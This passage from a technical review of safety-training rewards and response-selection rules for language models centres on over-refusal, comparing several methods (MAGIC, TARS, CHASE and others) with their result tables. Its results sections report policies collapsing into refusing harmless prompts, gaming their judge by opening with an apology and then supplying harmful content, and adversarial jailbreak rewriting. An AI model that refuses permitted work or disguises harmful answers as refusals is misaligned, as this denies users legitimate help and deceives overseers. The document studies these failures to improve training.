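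The defender gains a fixed amount, r_harm, if Qwen3Guard rates its response safe and loses the same amount if not. The defender also gains or loses a second amount, r_ref, depending on whether it was right to refuse. If both amounts are 1, the totals are as follows.

| Label of the original prompt | Refusal | Answer rated safe | Answer rated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Benign | 0 | 2 | 0 |

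Refusing a benign prompt now gets 2 less reward than answering it well. If the scorer wrongly flags a good answer, the answer and the refusal both get 0, but making r_ref larger than r_harm gives the answer the higher reward. The drawback, shown in the top row, is that a safe redirection gets less reward than a bare apology when Qwen3Guard doesn't count the redirection as a refusal.

Wen and colleagues compared MAGIC with Self-RedTeam, an earlier method in which a single model plays both attacker and defender.

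| Policy | Measure | Original | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Disguised harmful prompts that succeeded | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| | XSTest safe prompts answered | 94.0% | 90.4% | 94.5% |
| | Benign prompts in jailbreak style answered | 99.2% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Disguised harmful prompts that succeeded | 22.8% | 6.5% | 0.9% |
| | XSTest safe prompts answered | 93.6% | 92.4% | 88.8% |
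| | Benign prompts in jailbreak style answered | 100% | 99.2% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Disguised harmful prompts that succeeded | 18.7% | 9.4% | 1.2% |
| | XSTest safe prompts answered | 90.8% | 94.9% | 93.2% |
| | Benign prompts in jailbreak style answered | 99.2% | 93.6% | 96.8% |

No policy came close to refusing everything, and MAGIC blocked far more attacks than Self-RedTeam. Its effect on benign prompts was mixed, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored about five percentage points lower on both benign tests. Qwen3Guard supplied the training reward and also judged the safety tests, so the results may look better than they would under an independent judge. Wen and colleagues took the Self-RedTeam figures for Llama from that method's paper and didn't rerun the tests.

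The refusal term wasn't enough by itself. When Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without an attacker to rewrite the prompts, it answered 99.6% of the safe XSTest prompts but only 49.6% of the benign prompts written in jailbreak style. The model had probably learned to treat an elaborate disguise as a sign of harm. When they added an attacker that rewrote prompts but didn't learn, the model answered 81.2% of the safe XSTest prompts and 91.6% of the benign jailbreak-style prompts.

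#### When the label is wrong

This reasoning is based on the reward table, not on an experiment. If a benign prompt is labelled harmful, refusing gets a reward of 2 and a good answer gets 0, however accurate the scorer is. Scattered labelling mistakes do limited damage. If 5% of questions about kitchen knives have the wrong label, the other 95% still push the policy towards answering, and the policy cannot distinguish the two groups. Systematic mistakes are worse. If every prompt containing "kill" was labelled harmful, the policy can learn to refuse all of them, including questions about killing Python processes.

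A harmful prompt labelled benign creates the opposite problem. If r_ref and r_harm are equal, a refusal and a harmful answer both earn 0. If r_ref is larger, the harmful answer earns more than the refusal. A large refusal term therefore protects good answers from the scorer's false alarms but makes mislabelled harmful prompts more dangerous. The builder should check samples of the labels and the scorer's verdicts, and rely more on whichever has fewer errors.

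MAGIC can also get labels wrong because the label belongs to the original prompt, while the defender sees only the rewritten one. The attacker's reward rises when the defender's falls, so the attacker could gain by turning a harmless question into a harmful request. The prompt would still be labeled harmless, and the defender would lose reward for refusing it. A builder who trains with an attacker should check that the rewritten prompts still match their labels.

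#### Making the policy name the kind of prompt

A reward can also depend on whether the policy correctly identifies the kind of prompt. In *AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026), the policy writes a short plan, hidden from the user, before each response. The plan classifies the prompt as benign, a jailbreak or an attempt to extract confidential text, and commits the policy to answering, refusing or deflecting. The main part of the reward depends on both the plan and the response.

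| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0 |

If a policy refuses a request for a soup recipe by calling it a jailbreak, its plan is wrong and it loses 0.5. The zero in the bottom row is a weakness because, when the plan is wrong, an unsafe answer gets a higher reward than a safe one. Smaller reward terms for safety, leakage and helpfulness have to offset this gap.

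Jampani and colleagues tested several rewards on Qwen2.5-3B.

| Training | Benign prompts refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward for the answer only | 15.6% | 20.5% |
| Free-form explanation, then answer | 9.8% | 18.9% |
| Plan, with a weighted sum of rewards | 11.0% | 24.0% |
| Plan, with the reward above | 2.0% | 11.6% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in how the reward combines its terms. In the weighted sum, a correct plan is one of five terms, so the policy can classify a prompt wrongly, refuse it and still get most of the reward.

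The 2.0% is an average of three runs, while the answer-only figure comes from one run. The 300 benign test prompts came from ordinary chat, so the result is weak evidence of how the method handles harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to write plans still refused 11.0% of the benign test prompts. The method also needs correct labels, because a benign prompt marked as a jailbreak would train the policy to write the wrong plan and refuse.

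### Choosing the training prompts

#### Training with harmless prompts

Kim and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a policy to refuse every prompt, and how to prevent this. The football reply described above came from an early run in which they trained on harmful prompts alone. The reward reached 0.999 while responses shrank to about 350 tokens, as the policy stopped reasoning about requests and defaulted to refusing them.

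Kim and colleagues' remedy, TARS, adds two kinds of harmless prompt to the training set. Ordinary instructions encourage the policy to keep working out full answers. Prompts from the easier part of OR-Bench, which sound harmful but aren't, require it to distinguish them from harmful ones. The set holds 2,000 prompts, and they tried making 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of them harmful.

Each kind of prompt has its own reward. On harmless prompts, a general reward model scores how well the response completes the task. On harmful prompts, a moderation service estimates the response's harmfulness in several categories, and the reward depends on the highest estimate, u:

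$$r_{\text{safety}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u < 0.1\\ 1-u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Kim and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.1 to give the policy more freedom to explore. The cut-off also removes the small reward advantages that refusals have over other responses, which GRPO would otherwise magnify. For example, a refusal with an estimated harm of 0.01 gets no more reward than a redirection at 0.08.

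A larger share of harmful prompts made the policy safer, but it also refused more and reasoned for less time. Adding the ambiguous prompts reduced refusals without making the policy less safe. When Kim and colleagues scored harmful prompts with the general reward model, the trade-off between safety and refusal was similar, but separate rewards let them choose from a wider range of outcomes, including safer ones. The builder can therefore also use the share of harmful prompts to set the policy's threshold.

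#### Leaving harmless prompts out

For part of the training in *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on about 1,600 harmful prompts and no benign ones. Half were direct requests, and the other half were requests that an attacker model had disguised.

They give two reasons for thinking this safe. First, the starting model already answers benign prompts well, so they would provide almost no training signal. Second, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the model should remain helpful.

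Both reasons have gaps. A benign prompt that the policy always answers provides no training signal about refusing, but it starts to provide one once refusals spread. A lone refusal among seven better-scoring answers gets an advantage of −2.65 under the GRPO arithmetic given earlier, so benign prompts would begin to correct the policy when it needed correction. LoRA's added weights affect the response to every prompt. Lee and colleagues also trained only LoRA weights, and one of their Qwen2.5 policies ended up refusing 76.9% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard.

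The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Markasserithodi and colleagues add benign prompts in a second stage, where they train the policy to imitate its own best refusals and helpful answers to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They call the helpful answers critical at this stage. The paper describes the benign share both as one of three equal parts and as equal to the harmful share, which can't both be right.

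The finished policy refused none of 100 new Alpaca prompts, but it answered only 44.4% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. Wen and colleagues reported that the same starting model answered 90.8%, and Lee and colleagues found that it refused 8.0%.

| Type of safe XSTest prompt | Answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Words with two meanings | 44% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
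| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Games, fiction and other safe settings | 8% |

The policy refused 99.0% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, and a measure of how much usable harmful detail attackers obtained fell by 43.2%. Wen and colleagues' figures for the original model give a d′ of about 3.0 and a c of −0.16, while the policy's refusal rates give about 2.2 and −1.23. By these figures, the policy became much more likely to refuse and somewhat worse at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, although the two studies used different judges.

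Markasserithodi and colleagues regard the refusals of fiction and role-play as a strength, because many jailbreaks use such framings. An operator could reasonably choose to refuse these requests in a bank's assistant, but that would be a poor choice for a game company or a writing tool. The policy learned to refuse them without anyone deciding how heavily to penalize each kind of error. The training also lowered the policy's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

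The results suggest including benign prompts in training, particularly ones that sound dangerous. The second stage of CHASE contained only ordinary instructions, and the policy did well on ordinary instructions but badly on alarming wording. However, TARS and CHASE also differ in model size, reward and attacks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause. Running CHASE with and without benign prompts in its GRPO stage, and testing the policy after each stage, would show more clearly whether those prompts help. Such prompts don't always prevent over-refusal. Lee and colleagues used a training mix with 30% borderline prompts, and their Qwen2.5 policies still over-refused.

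### Rewarding more than the decision to refuse

A reward that checks only whether the policy refused gives a curt apology and a useful redirection the same score. Rule Based Rewards, a 2024 method, makes finer distinctions. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, a language model grades a response's safety against rules that developers can combine. A developer could use separate rules for whether a refusal is justified and how well it is worded.

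In CHASE, Markasserithodi and colleagues reward refusals according to their quality. Compliance with a harmful prompt earns 0, and a refusal earns between 0.55 and 1. Its position in that range depends 70% on its general quality and 30% on how well it directs the user to something safe and constructive. Under GRPO, the policy can still learn from a group of eight refusals because they can differ in quality. But this only improves the refusals and doesn't push a collapsed policy back towards answering. The reward also applies only to harmful prompts.

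#### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* proposes a reward for the reasoning that comes before an answer. In its tests, four open reasoning models given 1,000 harmful prompts rarely considered a harmful course of action, but when they did, their final answers tended to become harmful too. The paper argues that such models refuse ambiguous prompts because they never examine both readings to choose a safe one.

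On harmful prompts, the proposed method, SEAR, gives the reasoning a higher reward for exploring harmful content, up to a limit of 0.3, and gives the final answer a higher reward for being safe. To prevent collapse into refusals, training also includes harmless prompts, where SEAR rewards only helpfulness.

Adding the two rewards into one number for the whole response didn't work. The policy soon learned to give safe answers. Training then kept making its reasoning more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the policy became less helpful. When training skipped responses whose answers were already fully safe, the policy's reasoning became less harmful over time, which was the opposite of the aim. Giving the reasoning tokens and the answer tokens separate rewards and separate advantages worked.

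The paper combines two rates, safety under attack and compliance with harmless but alarming prompts, into one score by taking the square root of the average of their squares. A perfect score is 1. The 1.5-billion-parameter SEAR model scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 for the single-number version and 0.892 for a reward on the answer alone. A policy that refused everything would score 0.707, slightly more than one that was right 70% of the time on both tests. SEAR's 0.930 still rules out collapse, because even a model with perfect safety would need at least 85% compliance to reach it.

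The gain over the simpler rewards is modest, but it doesn't depend on a single lucky run, because each of these three results comes from averaging the weights of four trained models. SEAR has a drawback for a service that shows users the model's reasoning. In one example from the paper, the model refuses after its reasoning has covered how to blackmail someone. The operator would have to hide that text or filter it separately.

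### Validating the judge that supplies the reward

A well-designed reward formula still depends on the judge that supplies its numbers. Lee and colleagues propose a four-stage protocol for checking judges that return probabilities, and apply it to Jev. They call a verdict confident when Jev gives at least a 93% probability to either "harmful" or "not harmful". A confident miss is a harmful response that Jev confidently judges "not harmful".

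1. **Before training.** The builder fixes the wording of the judge's questions and chooses the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 95% of confident verdicts are correct. Lee and colleagues used 100 human-labelled responses for this.
2. **Offline checks.** The builder compares the judge's verdicts with human labels to find out whether it mostly misses harm or raises false alarms. This check produced the figures given earlier for Jev, 30 confident misses and no confident false alarms. Adding a sentence that claimed the response was safe changed at most 1.7% of its harmful verdicts.
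3. **During training.** Two other judges, which play no part in the reward, rate the policy's responses. The builder tracks confident misses as a share of all responses to harmful prompts. If that share clearly falls, the judge passes, and if it clearly rises, the builder needs another judge or another form of reward.
4. **Human audit.** People label a sample of responses from the end of training. Lee and colleagues had two annotators label 200.

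When the judge changes version, the builder repeats the offline checks, confirms that the threshold still works, and repeats the third stage on new training runs. Rescoring all 4,324 offline responses with a new version of Jev cost 14 cents. The new version had 29 confident misses and again no confident false alarms.

Among the responses that Jev confidently passed but the judge Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe or controversial, human annotators found only 13.3% harmful. The two annotators often disagreed, so many of these cases were hard to classify.

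The third stage of the protocol counts only harmful responses, so a policy that refused everything would pass with a perfect result. Lee and colleagues measured over-refusal separately, but none of the four stages requires this measurement. A builder should add a limit on the refusal rate for benign prompts and apply it separately to plain prompts and to those that only sound alarming.

#### What each form of reward did

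Lee and colleagues varied the basic reward described earlier, which penalised probable harm on harmful prompts and probable refusals on all others. They ran each version twice, and the table shows both runs. The last column shows how often another model preferred the trained policy's answers to the original's on ordinary instructions.

| Policy and reward | Successful attacks (HarmBench) | XSTest safe prompts refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | Preferred to original |
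|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 28.7% | 8.0% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Jev's probability | 4.0% / 15.3% | 6.0% / 7.2% | 25.6% / 15.7% | 22.7% / 34.1% |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict | 16.3% / 16.7% | 4.8% / 2.8% | 9.0% / 24.0% | 27.5% / 33.9% |
| gpt-4o-mini's yes-or-no verdict | 6.0% / 7.7% | 7.2% / 6.8% | 29.7% / 31.5% | 25.3% / 33.1% |
| Jev's probability plus helpfulness | 1.7% / 3.3% | 6.8% / 8.0% | 42.8% / 22.9% | 59.4% / 53.2% |
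| WildGuard's probability | 4.0% / 6.3% | 9.6% / 9.6% | 59.1% / 19.6% | 40.3% / 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 24.0% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Jev's probability | 5.3% / 4.7% | 10.0% / 20.8% | 47.8% / 76.9% | 16.8% / 19.7% |
| gpt-4o-mini's yes-or-no verdict | 17.0% / 19.7% | 6.4% / 5.2% | 19.2% / 15.5% | 17.8% / 25.6% |
| Jev's probability plus helpfulness | 2.7% / 11.7% | 24.4% / 10.4% | 70.2% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 46.5% |

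Even with refusals penalised, both policies trained with Jev's probability as the reward lost to their original versions on ordinary instructions. On those prompts, a short, careless answer received the same reward as a thorough one, provided that neither was a refusal. The average length of Llama's answers fell from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other.

Lee and colleagues fixed much of this by adding a helpfulness score to the reward for benign and general prompts:

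$$r = \frac{h}{4} - p_{\text{refusal}}$$

h is Jev's average helpfulness rating on a scale from 0 to 4, and p_refusal is its estimated probability of a refusal. With this reward, Llama's answers beat those of the original Llama despite still being shorter, and Qwen2.5's answers came close to those of its original. Attacks also succeeded less often than under the basic reward in three of the four runs.

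The helpfulness score didn't solve over-refusal. In both runs, Llama refused more of OR-Bench-Hard with the score than without it, and Qwen2.5 refused 70.2% in one run and 26.6% in the other. Lee and colleagues list refusal of borderline prompts as an open problem. Two runs of each version are too few, given how much they differ, to establish which reward causes the least over-refusal.

#### Whether a judge's errors predict what the policy learns

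With Jev's probability as the reward, the harm that Jev confidently missed fell in all 11 runs, according to Qwen3Guard. In one Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. A policy that exploited Jev's confident errors should have produced more of this harm, since all of those errors were missed harm. Training removed the harm that Jev could detect even faster, so confident misses usually made up a growing share of the remaining harm.

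Using Jev's yes-or-no verdict as the reward led to the predicted exploitation. Confident misses rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs, although the judge and its errors were the same. Under this reward, a response with a 45% probability of harm gets the same reward as one with 1%, so training does not push the policy to make doubtful responses safer. In 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, all eight responses got the same reward and so gave no training signal, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was a probability. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using the probability as the reward.

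Feng and colleagues had found that a refusal sentence could make WildGuard pass harmful responses, so a policy trained with WildGuard as the reward might learn to apologise and then comply. When Lee and colleagues used it as the reward, confident misses rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run, according to gpt-oss, one of their independent judges. Most of the responses behind the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content.

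This evidence is limited because the increase was statistically clear in only one of two runs, Qwen3Guard didn't detect it, and no person checked the responses. The same run also refused 59.1% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, so a policy can learn both to refuse harmless prompts and to disguise harmful answers as refusals.

Whether a judge erred toward false alarms or missed harm was a poor predictor of over-refusal. Jev had no confident false alarms, yet training on it made Qwen2.5 refuse far more harmless prompts. The judge gpt-4o-mini raised many false alarms on responses where Jev had low confidence, but Llama's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard hardly changed when gpt-4o-mini judged every response to a harmful prompt. A builder can use the offline check to decide which kind of missed harm to look for first, but measuring over-refusal requires testing the trained policy on benign prompts.

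## Selecting responses and tokens at generation time

A faulty scorer can make a service refuse harmless requests even if the policy is never trained on the scorer's ratings. The policy still generates the same mix of candidates, but the selection rule keeps only those with the best scores. If the scorer rates refusals highest, users can end up seeing mostly refusals even though the policy seldom generates them.

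### Choosing the highest-scoring response

In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N responses and the service sends the one with the highest score. Suppose the policy refuses the knife-sharpening question 2% of the time, and every refusal outscores every answer. The service then refuses whenever at least one of the N samples is a refusal:

$$P(\text{refusal sent}) = 1 - 0.98^{N}$$

The size of the margin makes no difference here, so a margin of 0.001 has the same effect as one of 0.5. In the earlier KL calculation, by contrast, a margin of 0.02 at β = 0.1 raised the refusal rate only from 2% to 2.4%.

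A few real answers may outscore every refusal. If 5% of samples are such answers and 2% are refusals, the service refuses only when its N samples include a refusal and none of those answers, which has probability 0.95^N − 0.93^N.

| Responses sampled (N) | Refusals always score highest | 5% of samples outscore every refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 8% | 7% |
| 16 | 28% | 13% |
| 64 | 73% | 3% |
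| 256 | 99% | Almost 0% |

Sampling more responses therefore either fixes the problem or makes it much worse, depending on whether the best answers score higher than a refusal. A refusal bonus causes harm when it raises the scores of refusals above those of the best answers. The average refusal margin doesn't show whether this has happened, so a builder who plans to use best-of-N should score many good answers to each benign prompt and check how often at least one scores higher than the refusal.

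### Six rules applied to the knife questions

Most services also measure helpfulness, and they can combine that score with the safety score in several ways. The next table applies six rules to the running example, with one answer and one refusal as the candidates for each question. The benign question appears three times: with a sound scorer, with a refusal bonus of 0.5, and with a scorer that gives the good answer 0.40 instead of 0.90. The weighted sum gives safety a weight of 0.61, near the middle of the range that works for the sound scorer.

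| Rule | Benign, sound scorer | Benign, refusal bonus | Benign, answer scored 0.40 | Harmful, all three scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the candidate with the highest safety score | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Send the candidate with the highest weighted sum | Answers | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Drop candidates below 0.5 for safety, then send the most helpful | Answers | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
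| Veto: take the most helpful candidate, but refuse if it is below 0.5 for safety | Answers | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| Send the candidate whose lower score is highest | Answers | Answers | Answers | Complies |
| Send the candidate with the highest product of the two scores | Answers | Answers | Answers | Complies |

The refusal bonus has no effect under a threshold, because a refusal at 0.99 already passes and a higher score gives a candidate no further advantage. But the threshold fails if the scorer under-rates good answers. At 0.40, the knife-sharpening answer does not pass, and only the refusal remains. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would keep that answer and still exclude the harmful instructions at 0.20. If the answer also scored 0.20, no threshold would separate it from the harmful instructions.

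The bonus can still cause harm under a threshold if it also applies to answers that only contain refusal wording. Feng and colleagues found scorers that pass harmful responses when those responses open with a refusal. If an apology raised the score of the instructions for getting a knife past security by 0.5, to 0.70, the instructions would pass the threshold and rank above the real refusal on helpfulness.

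The threshold and the veto give the same results here but differ when the policy also writes a safe redirection. On the harmful question, the threshold would select a redirection that scored 0.97 for safety and 0.30 for helpfulness, because it would be the most helpful candidate to pass. The veto would send a plain refusal, because it checks only the most helpful of all the candidates.

The minimum and product rules protect the benign answer from both faults, but they select the harmful instructions over the refusal. The harmful instructions have a minimum of 0.20 and a product of 0.16, while the refusal has a minimum of 0.10 and a product of about 0.10. Both rules would select the refusal if the helpfulness scorer gave 0.60 to a proper refusal of a harmful request, as long as it still gave 0.10 to the needless refusal of the benign one. A helpfulness scorer can do this only if it can distinguish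 harmful requests from benign ones, so these rules give it part of the safety scorer's job.

### Protecting the weaker objective during generation

Robust multi-objective decoding is a softer form of the minimum rule. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, designed it for builders who have several objectives and don't know how to weight them. It needs a value model for each objective, which predicts from a partial response how well the finished one will score. It then builds the response in blocks:

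1. The policy writes K possible next blocks of B tokens each. The main tests used 16 blocks of 16 tokens.
2. Every value model scores every block.
3. Starting from equal weights, the procedure repeatedly shifts weight towards the objective that is doing worst.
4. The service keeps the block with the highest weighted score and returns to step 1.

The procedure approximates this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w}\ \lambda\sum_{g} w_g V_g(\pi)\;-\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

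V_g is the expected score on objective g, the weights w sum to 1, and λ sets how far the scores can move the policy from its starting point.

A simplified calculation on the knife questions, without the KL penalty, shows how scorer faults affect the outcome. Let q be the probability of refusing. On the harmful question, expected safety is 0.20 + 0.79q and expected helpfulness is 0.80 − 0.70q. The policy that maximizes the lower of the two scores sets them equal, at q = 0.40, so it refuses the harmful request only 40% of the time. On the benign question, helpfulness is the lower score at every q, so the policy always answers.

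A refusal bonus of 0.5 leaves the benign result unchanged but reduces refusals of the harmful request to 30%, because safety then appears to need less protection and more of the weight goes to helpfulness. If the scorer instead scores the benign answer 0.40, the policy refuses the benign question 31% of the time. The real procedure keeps a single block instead of drawing one at random. The refusal and the harmful instructions tie at the balancing weight for the harmful question, about 0.470 on safety, so small scoring errors would determine which one the procedure keeps.

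Son and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-2-2B on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. A response won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower score of the original model's response. With GPT-4o as the judge, robust decoding won 59.1% of the time, against 57.6% for the same procedure with equal weights. If the judge rated all 1,024 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the difference could be chance. A policy that refused everything would do badly on this measure because of its low helpfulness, but the win rate doesn't show how often a model refuses harmful or benign prompts, so a builder would have to measure both rates separately.

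The procedure took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, about ten times as long as generating a single response. Training a model to imitate the selected responses removed the extra time and kept a win rate of 57.9%. The model would also learn any preference for refusals in the selection rule, and would keep it after the builder removed the rule.

### A risk budget in place of a threshold

A threshold judges each candidate separately. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, instead limit the average risk of a lottery over the candidates. The method works on finished responses and doesn't need access to the policy's internal workings:

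1. A scorer gives every candidate a helpfulness score and a risk score. The policy can do this itself by answering whether a response is good and whether it is potentially harmful. Each score is then the logarithm of the probability of "yes", out of "yes" and "no".
2. The procedure subtracts the scores of a standard refusal. This leaves each candidate's extra helpfulness, M, and extra risk, Δ.
3. A linear program (a standard method for maximising a sum under limits) finds the lottery π with the most extra helpfulness whose extra risk stays within a budget T.
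4. The service draws a response from the lottery or sends its most probable candidate. If no lottery meets the budget, it sends the refusal.

Step 3 solves:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i \pi_i M_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \pi_i \Delta_i \le T$$

When risk is measured relative to a refusal, the refusal bonus affects the decision, which it would not do under a plain threshold. Suppose risk is 1 minus the safety score and the budget is 0.10. With a sound scorer, the knife-sharpening answer has an extra risk of 0.09, so the service always sends it. If the scorer gives refusals a bonus of 0.5, the answer's extra risk rises to 0.59, and the lottery can select it with a probability of at most 0.10/0.59, or 17%.

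The lottery also gives the harmful instructions a probability of 13% with the sound scorer, because it uses its whole budget for helpfulness. Sending the most probable candidate avoids this, but with the bonus it always refuses the benign question. These figures use simple probabilities, whereas the published method uses logarithms.

#### Results on harmful and benign prompts

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh compared selection rules on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 harmful prompts, each with 16 human-labelled responses. Every rule in the table used the same Llama Guard 3 scores. Another model rated the quality of the refusals from 1 to 3.

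| Rule | Prompts with a safe selection | Expected share of unsafe responses | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest safety score | 436 | 15.7% | 1.99 |
| Estimated harm at most 0.5, then most helpful | 284 | 18.0% | 2.02 |
| Estimated harm at most 0.1, then most helpful | 392 | 10.9% | – |
| Safety Game, budget −2 | 419 | 15.5% | 2.11 |
| Safety Game, budget −5 | 436 | 1.1% | 2.01 |

The columns don't match exactly. For instance, 419 safe selections would mean 4.8% were unsafe, not 15.5%. The second column averages over each rule's probabilities, so the first probably counts only the most probable candidate.

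Safety Game's advantage over a threshold is also uncertain. The paper's text gives 338 safe selections for the best threshold, which puts Safety Game ahead by 81, but its results table lists 392, which reduces the lead to 27. The strict threshold had a lower expected share of unsafe responses than Safety Game with a budget of −2. Safety Game with a budget of −5 had a lower share than both, but with slightly lower refusal quality.

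A negative budget deserves caution. The formal description assumes a budget of at least zero, and a budget of −2 requires the lottery to look clearly less risky than the standard refusal. If the scorer overrates the refusal's safety, few lotteries will qualify, and step 4 will send the refusal to nearly everyone.

Safety Game rarely refused benign prompts. In a test with 50 ordinary requests and 50 on medical, financial, legal and security topics, it sent the standard refusal to 3 of the 100, again with a budget of −2. A threshold of 0.1 and a rule that ignored safety never sent the refusal. The test was mild because Llama Guard gave almost all the candidates an estimated harm of 0.04 or less, so it seldom under-rated a good answer.

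When the policies scored their own candidates on harmful prompts, the expected share of unsafe responses was 5.1% for Llama-2-7B, compared with 27.2% for the best alternative rule. Llama-3.2-1B did worse than its best alternative, at 41.5% compared with 22.0%, which Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute to the smaller model's poor scores. They prove that if no risk score is wrong by more than ε, reducing the budget by 2ε keeps the true extra risk within the original limit. The smaller budget guards against missed harm but also allows fewer benign answers.

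### Auctions between a helpfulness model and a safety scorer

An auction might seem a way to stop a scorer from exaggerating its preference for refusals. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each participant reports how much it values every option, and the option with the highest total wins. Each participant then pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. If v_j(y) is participant j's value for option y, and y* is the winner, participant i pays:

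$$p_i = \max_y \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(y)\;-\;\sum_{j\neq i} v_j(y^*)$$

After the payment, participant i is left with the total value of the winning option to everyone, minus an amount that its own report can't change. The mechanism picks the option with the highest reported total, so reporting true values is the best strategy, which is why the mechanism is called truthful.

On the benign knife question, the answer's total is 0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70 and the refusal's is 0.99 + 0.10 = 1.09, so the answer wins. If the safety scorer adds 1 to every refusal, the refusal's total rises to 2.09 and it wins. The scorer is then charged 0.70, the helpfulness lost by refusing. But by the scorer's own figures, the refusal is better by 1.99 − 0.90 = 1.09, which exceeds the charge, so lowering its reported score enough to let the answer win would reduce its score net of the charge.

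A VCG auction removes the incentive to misreport, but a scorer with a refusal bonus already reports the score it calculates. The outcome is the same as for an equally weighted sum, and the payment doesn't show whether the refusal was needed. Payments could change the scorer's reports only if developers used them as a training signal, because its parameters are otherwise fixed. These conclusions are derived from the VCG formula, not from experiments.

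#### Rewards that depend on whether the objection was right

Correcting a mistaken scorer takes information from outside the auction. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, use mechanism design in this way, though without an auction. They train one model to solve programming problems and another, the auditor, to decide whether to flag each solution. The auditor gains r_catch for flagging a bad solution, loses r_fp for flagging a good one, and pays r_audit for every check. If a solution is good with probability p, the expected gain from flagging it is:

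$$r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}} - p\,(r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}})$$

With a reward of 1 for a catch, a deduction of 0.1 for a check and no penalty for false alarms, flagging has a positive expected reward whenever p, the probability that the solution is good, is below 90%. A penalty of 1 for false alarms lowers that threshold to 45%. The penalty depends on whether the solution was in fact good, which is information that a VCG payment lacks.

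Fixed rewards can also stop working as the solver improves, because the auditor then has less to gain from checking and careless solutions can start to be rewarded again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added an outer procedure that tries different sets of rewards and favours those with the best overall results. With Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced hallucinations in programming by up to 52%. It also avoided a failure much like refuse-always collapse, in which the solver abstained almost every time when trained alone. The result may not carry over to safety scoring, because a computer can test whether code works, but judging whether an answer was harmful usually takes a person.

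### When several scorers help

Several scorers can correct one another if their errors are independent. The table assumes three scorers, each of which wrongly flags 10% of good answers and misses 10% of harmful ones.

| Rule | Good answers blocked | Harmful answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| One scorer decides | 10% | 10% |
| Block if any of the three objects | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Block if at least two object | 2.8% | 2.8% |
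| Block only if all three object | 0.1% | 27.1% |

A majority vote reduces both error rates, while the other two rules lower one and raise the other. If all three scorers make identical mistakes, both rates are 10% under every rule. Partial overlap also removes much of the benefit. If half of each scorer's errors occur in cases that all three get wrong, a majority vote still errs in about 5.8% of cases.

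Safety scorers are likely to share an erroneous preference for refusals, because scorers trained on data such as WildGuardMix and GR-Train can learn the same shortcut. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that combining judges reduced their bias towards apologies without removing it.

The way a builder combines scores also affects the refusal bonus. If one scorer in three has a refusal bonus of 0.5, their average has a bonus of 0.17 and their median has none. If all three have the bonus, so do the average and the median. The builder can check how much the scorers' errors overlap by comparing the rate of joint errors with the rate expected by chance. If two scorers each block 10% of good answers and their errors are independent, they should block the same answer in about 1% of cases. If they block the same answer in 8% of cases, the second scorer adds little to the first.

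#### Scorers that always pass or always object

A completely broken scorer is a harder test of a voting rule. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) defines such rules for software projects in which AI agents check one another's work. Each checking agent, or validator, returns "pass", "warn" or "blocker". A single "blocker" stops the work under every rule. Otherwise, work proceeds when at least k of the N validators return "pass", where k is 1 for the "any" rule, more than half of N for "majority", and N for "unanimous".

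These definitions imply that no voting rule withstands both kinds of broken validator. Under the "any" rule, a validator that always passes lets everything through. Under the "unanimous" rule, one that always warns prevents agreement, and one that always returns "blocker" stops everything for any value of k. If a chat service gave each scorer a veto, a scorer that rejected every substantive answer would likewise block them all.

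If no single validator can block an answer, a majority vote of three still works when one validator always passes or always objects, but it becomes less accurate. If the other two validators are each wrong 10% of the time and the broken one always passes, a harmful answer needs only one more vote, and 19% of harmful answers get through, compared with 2.8% when all three validators work. If the broken one always objects, the service blocks 19% of good answers.

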